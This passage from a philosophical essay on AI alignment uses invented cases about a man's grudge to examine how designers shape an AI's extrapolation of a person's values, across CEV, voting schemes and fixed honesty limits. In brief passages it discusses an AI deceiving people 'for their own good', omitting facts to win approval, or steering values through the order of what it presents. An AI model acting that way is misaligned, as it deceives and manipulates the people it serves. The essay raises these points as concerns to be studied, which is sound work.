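Premise 4 holds for any designer, but it doesn't distinguish between determining a result and controlling it. Suppose Ruth and Owen each design an AI for Daniel, and both choose E followed by B. Ruth has simulated all four procedures and wants one that ends his hatred. Owen doesn't know what any of them would do, and picks the first one on the list.

Daniel forgives Victor in both cases, and in both he would have kept hating him if the designer had picked B followed by E. So Ruth and Owen both determined the result. But only Ruth controls whether Daniel forgives Victor, because if she had wanted him to keep hating Victor, she would have picked a procedure with that result, while Owen would still have taken the first on the list if he had wanted the same. If "decides" in the argument's conclusion means "controls", the argument also needs the premise that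 the designer can foresee the result.

A designer can have more or less control over the result. If she picks blindly among the four procedures, she has an even chance of getting the result she would like for Daniel, but this rises to 80 per cent if her forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time. She can also control totals without controlling what happens to any individual. The figures from the invented trial with old grudges wouldn't let her predict what would happen to Daniel, but among a million similar people, her choice of order would determine whether about 300,000 or 500,000 kept their hatred.

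*Constructive Alignment* (2026), which is about how AI systems influence what people want, argues that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral. It assigns responsibility for the design of those interactions as well as for their outcomes. On that view, Owen is responsible for choosing a procedure blindly, even though nobody can accuse him of steering Daniel. And once a few thousand people have gone through the procedure, anyone can count how many stopped hating, so if Owen keeps using it, he knows roughly what it does.

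### The programmers' part in coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky accepted much of this argument in his 2004 essay. He wrote that the choices of even nice programmers who based the AI on all of humanity could make a huge difference to the future, since "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He compared their influence to that of a bird chirping outside their window, because small things can have large effects. The comparison fits Owen, who knows as little as the bird about what effects he is having, but it doesn't fit Ruth.

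He hoped to limit the programmers' influence by making the first version of the procedure temporary. It would only need to work well enough to find out what procedure people would want instead. It could then rewrite itself, replace itself with something quite different, or shut down if people wouldn't want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes.

This applies the regress in practice, so it works only as well as the regress does. If every reasonable first version leads to the same replacement, it doesn't matter which one the programmers start with. Yudkowsky thought this might happen, but he also thought different first versions might lead to different replacements, each best by its own standard. That didn't worry him much as long as people ended up somewhere good. For the Daniel who approves of whatever procedure he has been through, replacing the first version wouldn't undo the programmers'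 choice.

The programmers must also choose some settings before the first run. One participant in an online discussion of CEV pointed out that CEV can't determine how much agreement the AI needs before it acts, because the AI needs that setting to begin. A small minority can block almost anything if the requirement is too strict, but 99 per cent of people could agree to kill the other 1 per cent if it is too lax.

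Yudkowsky refused to write even a bill of rights into the first version. He expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and guessed that a later version would include its own list. He tested such ideas by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely didn't want to ruin the future. He would advise them not to write in their own moral principles, so he followed the same advice.

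The test is awkward for Ruth because if she may start with the family to remove hatred, a designer who admires vendettas may start with the record to preserve it. Ruth can answer that she is right about hatred and the other designer is wrong. She is probably right, but she would be relying on her own moral view, not on anything she has learned about Daniel.

### Looking at the result and trying again

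Programmers who look at what a procedure produces before they switch it on gain some of Ruth's foresight. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at its result and are horrified that the future contains no glorious deaths in combat. Looking may tempt them to override a result that is better than anything they would have chosen, but if they refuse to look on principle, they may miss a fault that turns their world into paperclips. One suggested compromise is to let a single person see the result and answer only yes or no. To keep any other information from getting out, the room where that person sees the result could contain explosives that go off if the answer is no.

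Yudkowsky discussed a similar "Last Judge" in 2004. He held that programmers could refuse to go ahead with a CEV but could not steer it. A yes-or-no answer still gives them some control if they can write a new procedure after each no. He would allow them about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Arbital warns against trying a dozen, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

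For the whole future of humanity, 1.6 bits is very little, but whether one want survives is a yes-or-no question, which takes at most one bit to settle. If each new procedure has an independent, even chance of removing Daniel's hatred, a designer who tries three has a 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5 per cent chance of finding one that does. The programmers of a CEV would hardly be thinking about Daniel when choosing a procedure, but a company that builds an AI for him might be.

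Yudkowsky also warned about the moral hazard of claiming to know another person's volition. He didn't think we should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Even if an AI could forecast perfectly where each procedure would take Fred, a human choosing among the procedures may still have the urge to interfere that worried Yudkowsky.

One objection on Arbital's page is that whoever chooses how to combine people's wishes is deciding what the AI will do, and that any appeal to justice is sophistry. The reply is to consider what a designer would do if they were trying not to be a jerk. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that every choice is equally selfish, but it still leaves the choice with the designer.

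### A quiet procedure or an open rule

Suppose Ruth wants malice to have no influence on any AI she designs. She could use a procedure that starts with the offender's family for everybody and let it remove whatever hatred it can. Or she could announce a rule, like Harsanyi's, that malice doesn't count.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend open rules for AI more generally. They want every system to meet a fixed floor, whatever its users prefer. The system should aim at competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and it may adapt to people's differing values only above that floor. They reject having all the affected parties negotiate standards, because including people whose values violate the floor may lead to standards that endorse those values. The floor would stop an AI from fabricating evidence against Victor or helping Daniel intimidate him, but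 it would not stop Daniel from wishing him ill.

The open rule is easier to describe honestly, because "We don't count wishes for other people to suffer" states it completely. If Ruth's AI instead tells Daniel, "On reflection, you would forgive him," the statement is true under two of the four procedures. A complete statement would add that he would not forgive Victor under the other two, and that Ruth chose the procedure. Kazeev and Phan count strategic incompleteness as a form of dishonesty when a system uses it to win approval, and an AI that left out those facts to please Daniel would fit that description.

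Kazeev and Phan's ban on lying doesn't protect people from every kind of paternalism, though. They worry that an AI rewarded for good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. They therefore prohibit even benevolent lies. But they let the AI choose, as an honest clinician may, how to frame information, what to emphasize and in what order to present it. An AI could end a hatred that Daniel would otherwise have come to endorse just by taking him to Victor's family first, without telling him anything false.

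Daniel can also contest a rule more easily, since he can read it. To contest the procedure, he would have to know that a different order would have given a different result, and he couldn't learn that by going through it once.

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) gives some evidence of how this can happen. Participants helped design AI agents to represent their preferences about household energy. Most came to think that their agents represented them well, but an independent check found mixed results. The agents' answers were more alike and more decisive than people's own, and matched them least well where people disagreed with each other. Some participants preferred the agent's answer and changed their own view to match it. No participant could have noticed the systematic biases, which showed up only when the researchers compared many people. The study didn't deal with hatred,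 and its agents weren't extrapolating anyone's values, but a procedure that softened everyone's values might similarly seem accurate to each person who used it.

Yudkowsky didn't want a CEV to explain itself to the people it served, because he thought that arguing with them, or even showing them its reasoning, would discourage them from working out their own philosophies. That is a respectable reason, but without an explanation Daniel would have nothing specific to dispute.

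The rule and the procedure are closer on respect for the person. An AI that follows the rule treats Daniel as someone with a want it refuses to serve. An AI that follows Ruth's procedure attributes to him a change of heart he hasn't had, and he may feel as Fred does about the politician. But the procedure draws on Daniel's real capacity to sympathize with Victor's family, which the rule ignores. If he already suspects that his hatred isn't the best of him, he may feel better understood by an AI that follows the procedure.

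One participant in the online discussion of CEV argued that the more confident someone is that extrapolation will produce a certain result, the more willing they should be to write that result in directly. This is a useful test for designers who prefer the procedure. If Ruth is certain that reflection would remove malice from everyone, she should have little objection to an explicit rule. If she resists writing it, she may not be so certain. Or she may worry that a written rule would remain in force even if it turned out to be mistaken, as a rule against all resentment might. That is a better reason, but it works only if she is willing to accept an extrapolation that keeps the malice.

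### The case for letting the designer decide

A designer who refuses to remove Daniel's hatred also makes a choice. If Ruth starts with the record, or takes Daniel as he is today, the hatred stays. She has already seen all four results, so she can't choose without knowing them. If she flips a coin, she has decided to give Daniel's wish for Victor's pain an even chance of surviving.

Victor also has a claim, because he has no say in the procedure but will bear the consequences if the AI acts on Daniel's values. If Ruth wrongly removes the hatred, Daniel loses a satisfaction, but if she wrongly keeps it, Victor may be in pain for years. Since Daniel's own psychology allows either result, it would be strange to forbid Ruth to consider the person who has most to lose. Daniel couldn't complain that the forgiving endpoint had nothing to do with him, although he could complain if she told him it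 was the only one.

There are precedents for openly shaping people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* notes that public health bodies treat a preference for smoking as partly the product of misinformation and addiction, and so as something they may legitimately try to change. The same reasoning may apply to an obsessive hatred, if it is enough like an addiction. That reasoning applies less well to Daniel if he is right about what Victor did and can think about other things.

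But Victor's claim is mainly about what the AI does, and an AI can refuse to hurt him while recording that Daniel would like him hurt. Removing the hatred from the model could put Victor in danger. Suppose Daniel asks for Victor's new address. If the AI's model of Daniel contains only goodwill, the AI may assume that he wants to make peace, whereas a model that includes his wish for Victor to suffer gives it a reason to be careful. So concern for the victim supports limiting what the AI will do more clearly than it supports leaving the want out of the model.

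Designers also have a claim, because nobody is obliged to build a tool for someone else's cruelty. Arbital argues that contributors should have the power to reject a CEV, since fairness doesn't oblige them to run something they would regret having built. By the same reasoning, Ruth could decline to build an AI that serves Daniel's hatred and tell him why, without claiming that he would have forgiven Victor.

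## Ways to reduce the designer's influence

If Ruth declines to build an AI for Daniel, someone else may build one and face the same choice. Several proposals would let her build it while reducing her influence over the result. For each proposal, we can ask what happens to a malicious want that only some procedures keep, and who makes the choice if Ruth doesn't.

### Running many procedures and counting

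Ruth could avoid relying on a single procedure. Suppose her AI simulates Daniel's reflection 100 times, with a different admissible procedure in each run. In 60 runs he drops his wish for Victor to suffer, and in 40 he keeps it. In the 60 forgiving runs he also acquires a new want, which is to help pay for Victor's medical treatment. (These numbers are invented.)

Ruth still needs a rule that turns 100 results into one. Here are three:

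| Rule | Wish for Victor to suffer | Wish to pay for Victor's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority of runs | The AI drops it | The AI adds it |
| Keep a present want unless every run drops it | The AI keeps it | The rule doesn't cover new wants |
| Act only on wants found in every run | The AI does nothing for it | The AI does nothing for it |

All three rules are reasonable. Majority rule makes it less likely that the AI will mistake one odd path for Daniel's considered view. The rule that keeps present wants respects the fact that Daniel does want Victor to suffer. Unanimity stops the AI from acting on a want that Daniel could reasonably have lost. But the three rules give different outcomes for the same man and the same 100 runs, so Ruth still influences the result when she picks the rule.

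Ruth also influences the result when she picks the runs. Suppose 50 runs began with Victor's family and 50 with the record of the betrayal, and Daniel dropped his wish in 45 of the first group but only 15 of the second, for a total of 60. If Ruth had instead started 20 runs with the family and 80 with the record, we would expect him to drop it in about 18 + 24 = 42, and majority rule would keep the wish. Splitting the runs evenly between the two starting points is also a choice, since Ruth could just as well have balanced them by how long they last or whom Daniel meets, and that might have changed the count.

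This kind of rebalancing doesn't affect the other two rules, because both groups of runs contain both results. Those rules depend instead on the number of runs. If Ruth tried only three procedures at random, there would be about a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) that Daniel dropped his wish in all three, and she would then wrongly conclude that reflection always removes it. If a want survives in only 1 per cent of procedures, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it would be dropped in all of ten random runs, but less than a 1 per cent chance that it would be dropped in all of 500. A designer who hopes to call a want robustly dropped therefore has a reason to stop early. Ruth would have less control if she had to announce the rule and the list of runs before seeing any results.

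### Being quicker to stop than to act

Yudkowsky proposed a more flexible version of the unanimity rule for coherent extrapolated volition. He wrote it for the wishes of all humanity, but we can apply it to Daniel's 100 runs by treating each run as a voter.

In his scheme, the AI needs less agreement to prevent one specific thing than to steer the world into one specific outcome, and the narrower the outcome, the more agreement it needs. Spread, the unpredictability of what someone would want, weakens both kinds of instruction, but it weakens instructions to bring something about much faster than it weakens instructions to prevent something.

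Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but was probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the forecast is wrong, we lose very little by protecting them.

Only 40 of the 100 runs favour harming Victor, which is too few for such a specific action, so the AI wouldn't do it. The forgiving runs also count against hurting him, and they keep much of their weight even though the runs disagree. The rule therefore blocks much path-dependent malice without requiring Ruth to judge that hatred is bad.

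The rule also blocks path-dependent kindness. Paying for Victor's treatment is a specific action too, and the 60 runs out of 100 that favor it are well short of agreement. The vengeful runs can also issue a "don't" by telling the AI not to help him. If Victor is already ill, a vengeful Daniel may only need the AI to do nothing. The AI then acts on neither the wish to harm Victor nor the wish to help him, but Victor goes on suffering, as the vengeful runs wanted.

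The result also depends on the situation when the AI starts work. If Daniel's firm already pays Victor a small pension, stopping the payments would be a specific act, so the AI would probably let them continue. If the firm pays him nothing, starting a pension would be the specific act, so the AI probably wouldn't start one. Much of the result therefore depends on what happened before Ruth switched the AI on rather than on her choices, although she still has to decide how much agreement is enough.

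When the disagreement was too great, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. Calling a programmer would return Daniel's case to Ruth. But he also wrote that where the future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, the AI should keep their options open and wait. This would reduce Ruth's influence considerably. Daniel would meet Victor's family or not in the ordinary course of his life, and the AI would work with whatever he came to want. The order of events might still determine whether he forgave Victor, but no designer would have chosen that order.

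Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that these rules probably didn't belong in the first version of the procedure, except perhaps in a form that left it easy to change. He worried that requiring broad agreement for every change would make it too hard for people to move away from the programmers' initial solution. So a rule that makes the AI cautious may also make the designer's mistakes harder to correct.

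### A vote among ideal selves

The philosopher who invented Greenie, whose ideal selves include a conservationist and an eco-terrorist, considered letting such selves vote on what the actual person should do. The details of the vote matter a great deal, as we can see by giving Daniel's 100 simulated selves three options:

- Forty selves want revenge. Their second choice is to send Victor money without seeing him, because they couldn't bear his company.
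- Thirty-five selves want to revive the friendship. Their second choice is to send money.
- Twenty-five selves want to send money. Their second choice is friendship.

If each self votes only for its favourite, revenge wins with 40 votes, even though the other 60 selves rank it last and it would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the other options. The philosopher notes this familiar fault in simple voting and thinks it is better to have the selves rank the options. One way to count the rankings is the Borda count, which, with three options, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Sending money then wins with 125 points, ahead of friendship with 95 and revenge with 80.

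This fits the philosopher's hunch that extreme selves would usually lose, because their preferences tend to cancel out. Greenie's selves would probably choose one of her peaceful careers over terrorism or the death cult. A theorem about voting would guarantee a result near the middle, but only under demanding conditions, including that the options lie along a single line. The philosopher doubts that Greenie's careers lie along one, and asks why they should be ordered by extremity even if they do.

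For Daniel, the result also depends on who writes the ballot. Suppose it lists three kinds of revenge: exposing Victor's old tax evasion, bankrupting him and having him beaten up. All 100 selves prefer exposure to bankruptcy and bankruptcy to a beating, but their views are otherwise unchanged. With five options, a first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on. Exposure now wins with 280 points to 245 for sending money, although 60 selves still put every kind of revenge at the bottom. Sending money would still win if the options were compared two at a time. So Ruth could change the result by changing either the list of options or the counting method.

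Weighting votes by how strongly each self feels might also favour the extreme selves. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent. The vengeful Daniels could likewise outweigh the others, since they may care far more about revenge than the others care about friendship or money. The middle position in a group can also be malicious. In the earlier example, Nadia, who lost her savings, kept her hatred under all four procedures, so a vote among her ideal selves would only decide what form the hatred should take.

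The philosopher expects some voting method could solve most of the technical problems, but has a more basic objection. Real people can't compute an election among thousands of hypothetical selves when they need to decide, and the result might not motivate them if they could. The selves may also vote the same way for incompatible reasons. One Daniel might send money out of pity, and another because he would enjoy seeing Victor live on his charity. If the AI counts only votes for actions, it could record Daniel as generous even though some votes came from malice.

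### Letting Daniel choose whom to trust

The philosopher prefers to leave the choice to the actual person. Suppose Daniel could see all his ideal selves and choose which one to be. He should then do what that self would want him to do. The chosen self acts as a trustee, using its own judgment about what is good for Daniel rather than just carrying out his present wishes. People already do something similar when they choose a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they dislike the person they would have to become.

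The philosopher argues that Daniel may as well have the final say, since none of the candidates has a better claim than the others: all have full information and make no errors of reasoning. We consulted ideal selves because the real Daniel is poorly informed and not very consistent, but on this view idealization has already dealt with those faults.

A simpler rule would automatically pick the ideal self closest to the present Daniel. As with Greenie, the answer could depend on how we measure closeness. His hatred is intense but only three years old, while he has wanted to be a decent man since childhood.

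The philosopher thinks the rule would be wrong even with an agreed measure, because Daniel's present wants are just facts about his psychology, with no special authority that would justify staying near them. None of his ideal selves is more truly him than the others, since each is a better-informed version of the same man. Keeping more of his present wants wouldn't necessarily give him a richer personality, as a defender of the rule might claim, because an ideal self can develop many new values from a few old ones. A preference for rich personalities over single-minded ones would also need a justification from outside Daniel's wants.

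Suppose Daniel chooses freely while he still wants Victor to suffer. The forgiving selves would all deny him that, and the vengeful selves would pursue it with better information than he has now. If his hatred matters more to him than anything else, he will pick a vengeful self. The philosopher accepts this kind of result, since Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and feel she had found what she was looking for all along.

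But Daniel would be choosing a whole outlook and the life that goes with it, which may help if he has mixed feelings. He might see that at seventy the vengeful self still collects news about Victor and has lost touch with everyone else, and decide he doesn't want to be that man. Fred, who wanted to kill Steve but hoped to stop hating people, would presumably choose a gentle self, while the version of Fred who admired his unforgiving grandfather would choose an unforgiving one. Trusteeship leaves the decision to the person more fully than any vote does, so it gives Victor no protection if Daniel chooses the vengeful self.

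Ruth would still have some influence. Nobody can look at thousands of ideal selves, so the AI must either show Daniel a small selection or predict what he would choose if he could see them all. If he saw ten selves, he might choose differently depending on whether he met the forgiving ones first or last. The proposal works only if there is a definite answer to what he would choose. Otherwise, the original problem returns. In an online discussion of hypothetical selves as advisers, one commenter observed that the advice would depend on which group of advisers was consulted and how, and that nobody can choose among these options from a neutral position.

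Daniel might also change his mind. Suppose he picks a forgiving ideal self in January but begins to plot against Victor in March. The philosopher replies that Daniel's ideal selves in March come from the man he is in March, who has made a commitment and perhaps a few apologies, so it isn't enough that one of his January selves would have approved of the plot. But if one of his March ideal selves would still plot after taking the commitment and any apologies into account, Daniel makes no rational mistake by plotting. His January choice therefore protects Victor only as far as Daniel cares about keeping to it.

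### Small steps that approve each other

Another commenter in that discussion suggested reaching an ideal self gradually. We would slightly improve a person's situation or thinking, let the improved person approve the next change, and repeat. At each step we would defer only to someone we had good reason to trust more than ourselves. The commenter didn't think this could define what is good, but thought it a useful guide for people too busy with catastrophes or conflict to work out their values directly.

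Today's Daniel might reject a forgiving version of himself, but he could hardly object to one who had slept properly for a month. That version might then agree to a change that today's Daniel would have refused. A want that depends on exhaustion or panic would probably disappear early, whatever the later steps were.

The commenter also warned that even simple steps involve judgments about value. People have conflicting desires, and different ways of improving a person could change the balance between those desires. This is easier to see in groups, where the first reforms may change who has power over later ones.

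A hypothetical example shows how this might happen to Daniel. He has two conflicting desires, to see Victor suffer and to be a fair man, and each starts with 50 points. The AI can first improve either his sleep or his memory, and he would gladly accept either. Better sleep makes him less irritable and moves five points from hatred to fairness. Better memory brings back the details of the betrayal and moves five points the other way. After that, the stronger desire determines which improvement he approves. If fairness is ahead, he agrees to meet Victor's family, and if hatred is ahead, he agrees to study the record. Each further step moves another five points in the same direction.

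After ten steps, one desire has all 100 points and the other has none. Daniel approved every step on both paths, and he is glad at the end of either one. The choice to improve his sleep or his memory determined whether he would forgive Victor, though it looked like a medical decision. If Ruth's AI offers the improvements, Ruth can influence Daniel's values by choosing the order in which it offers them, and his approval at each step won't reveal her influence.

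The commenter expected the method to lose its value once it had fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, leaving hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. This suggests using it only at the beginning. Ruth could let Daniel recover from exhaustion and correct his false beliefs, then stop before any step that seemed likely to decide the outcome. But she would have to recognize those steps in advance, and in the example the first step decided the outcome.

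Somebody else proposed a precaution for risky lines of thought. Several copies of a person would enter a locked room, follow the line of thought and write down their conclusion. A supervising copy would read it only if they all passed a lie-detector test while saying they had met no idea dangerous to the mind. This might catch an argument that works like brainwashing. But if Daniel is determined to keep his grudge, he might regard compassion for Victor as the danger, and the test would then block the conclusion of copies who had forgiven Victor.

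### Limits that no extrapolation can override

We could instead leave Daniel's values as they are and limit what any AI may do about them. Kazeev and Phan propose a floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that even an extrapolated want can't override. If an AI can't do what someone asks without breaking one of these constraints, it can always refuse.

Kazeev and Phan argue that their proposal relies less than CEV does on predicting people's ultimate wants, because almost any set of goals is easier to achieve with accurate information, honest dealing and predictable rules. CEV's method of extrapolation assumes accuracy and competence, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. An AI following CEV would deceive people for their own good if it concluded that idealized humans would approve, whereas Kazeev and Phan's proposal would ban such lies even then.

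An AI with these constraints would refuse to commit fraud for Daniel however many of the 100 runs favoured it. But accuracy, honesty and lawfulness would still allow it to help him write a letter to Victor that is truthful, legal and as painful to read as possible. Kazeev and Phan say that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain. Whoever writes those limits would then decide whether the AI helps Daniel with the letter.

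They also offer a test for which values an AI should accommodate. A value passes if no external benchmark shows one side of the disagreement to be correct and adopting either side doesn't violate the constraints. They have in mind disagreements such as individualism versus collectivism. Taken literally, though, the test might also allow a private wish for someone to suffer, since no measurement shows the wish to be wrong and an AI can record it without lying or breaking a law.

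One objection is that the constraints reflect a particular Western tradition. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of them comes from within some tradition, but reply that we can check each constraint against something other than popular opinion. For example, we can check accuracy against the facts, and honesty against what the system itself represents as true. This is a good answer to the charge that the constraints merely copy the designers' preferences, but it doesn't make the constraints neutral, because somebody chose these benchmarks rather than, say, how much suffering an action causes. Kazeev and Phan also allow some compromise on how strictly to enforce honesty and lawfulness, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch.

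Yudkowsky was much more reluctant to fix limits in advance, even against extreme cruelty. He considered the possibility that only 20 per cent of people care about being nice. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, because they would lose nothing by it. He still thought it dangerous to rule this out by adjusting the first version of CEV, since the adjustment might contain errors or exclude something that made more sense than he realized. He relied instead on the programmers' right to abandon the project.

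Fixed limits give the designer more influence over what the AI may do, but they reduce the need for anyone to settle what Daniel would ultimately want. Kazeev and Phan also want developers to publish each version of the limits and explain their reasons for it, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. Victor and Daniel could both use that process.

### Doing without an endpoint

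Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that an AI needs to find an endpoint. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they reject the idea that a society has a hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse. They think that societies contain disagreements no argument can remove, and that people live together despite them because they have ways of preventing and resolving conflicts, such as a shared sense of what behaviour is appropriate in a given situation.

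Among strangers, this common sense comes largely from norms, which people maintain by approving or disapproving of each other's behaviour. No one can change the norms alone. Leibo and colleagues point out that language models already learn much of this common sense from human writing. Researchers once worried about how to teach a cleaning robot to throw away a sweet wrapper but put aside a lost phone. Now they can simply tell a robot that runs on a language model to behave as a human janitor would.

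An AI of this kind wouldn't need to know whether Daniel would eventually forgive Victor. If Daniel asked for Victor's address, it would consider how a decent assistant responds to such a request from someone with a grudge.

The decision then belongs mainly to the community whose norms the AI follows, although Ruth may have to choose that community. If Daniel lives in a town that admires vendettas, the AI might treat revenge as appropriate. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that social approval can sustain bad behaviour as well as good. Daniel and Victor may also find norms harder to challenge than published limits, because people follow many norms without being able to state them.

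*Positive Alignment*, the paper on AI and human flourishing, gives the individual a larger role. It distinguishes guidance that people consent to from guidance that experts impose on them. People who consent authorize an AI to align their immediate actions with their own higher goals. One person might choose a system that only follows instructions, and another might choose one that supports their long-term development.

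Daniel could therefore ask an AI to help him stop brooding about Victor, and it could help without claiming to know where his reflection would end. The Fred who admires his grandfather could ask for help staying angry, and his consent would be just as real. *Positive Alignment* requires every system to remain safe and cooperative whatever its user chooses, so Steve's safety would depend on how people interpreted that requirement. The paper proposes that many legitimate centres of oversight share such decisions, so no designer would make them alone.
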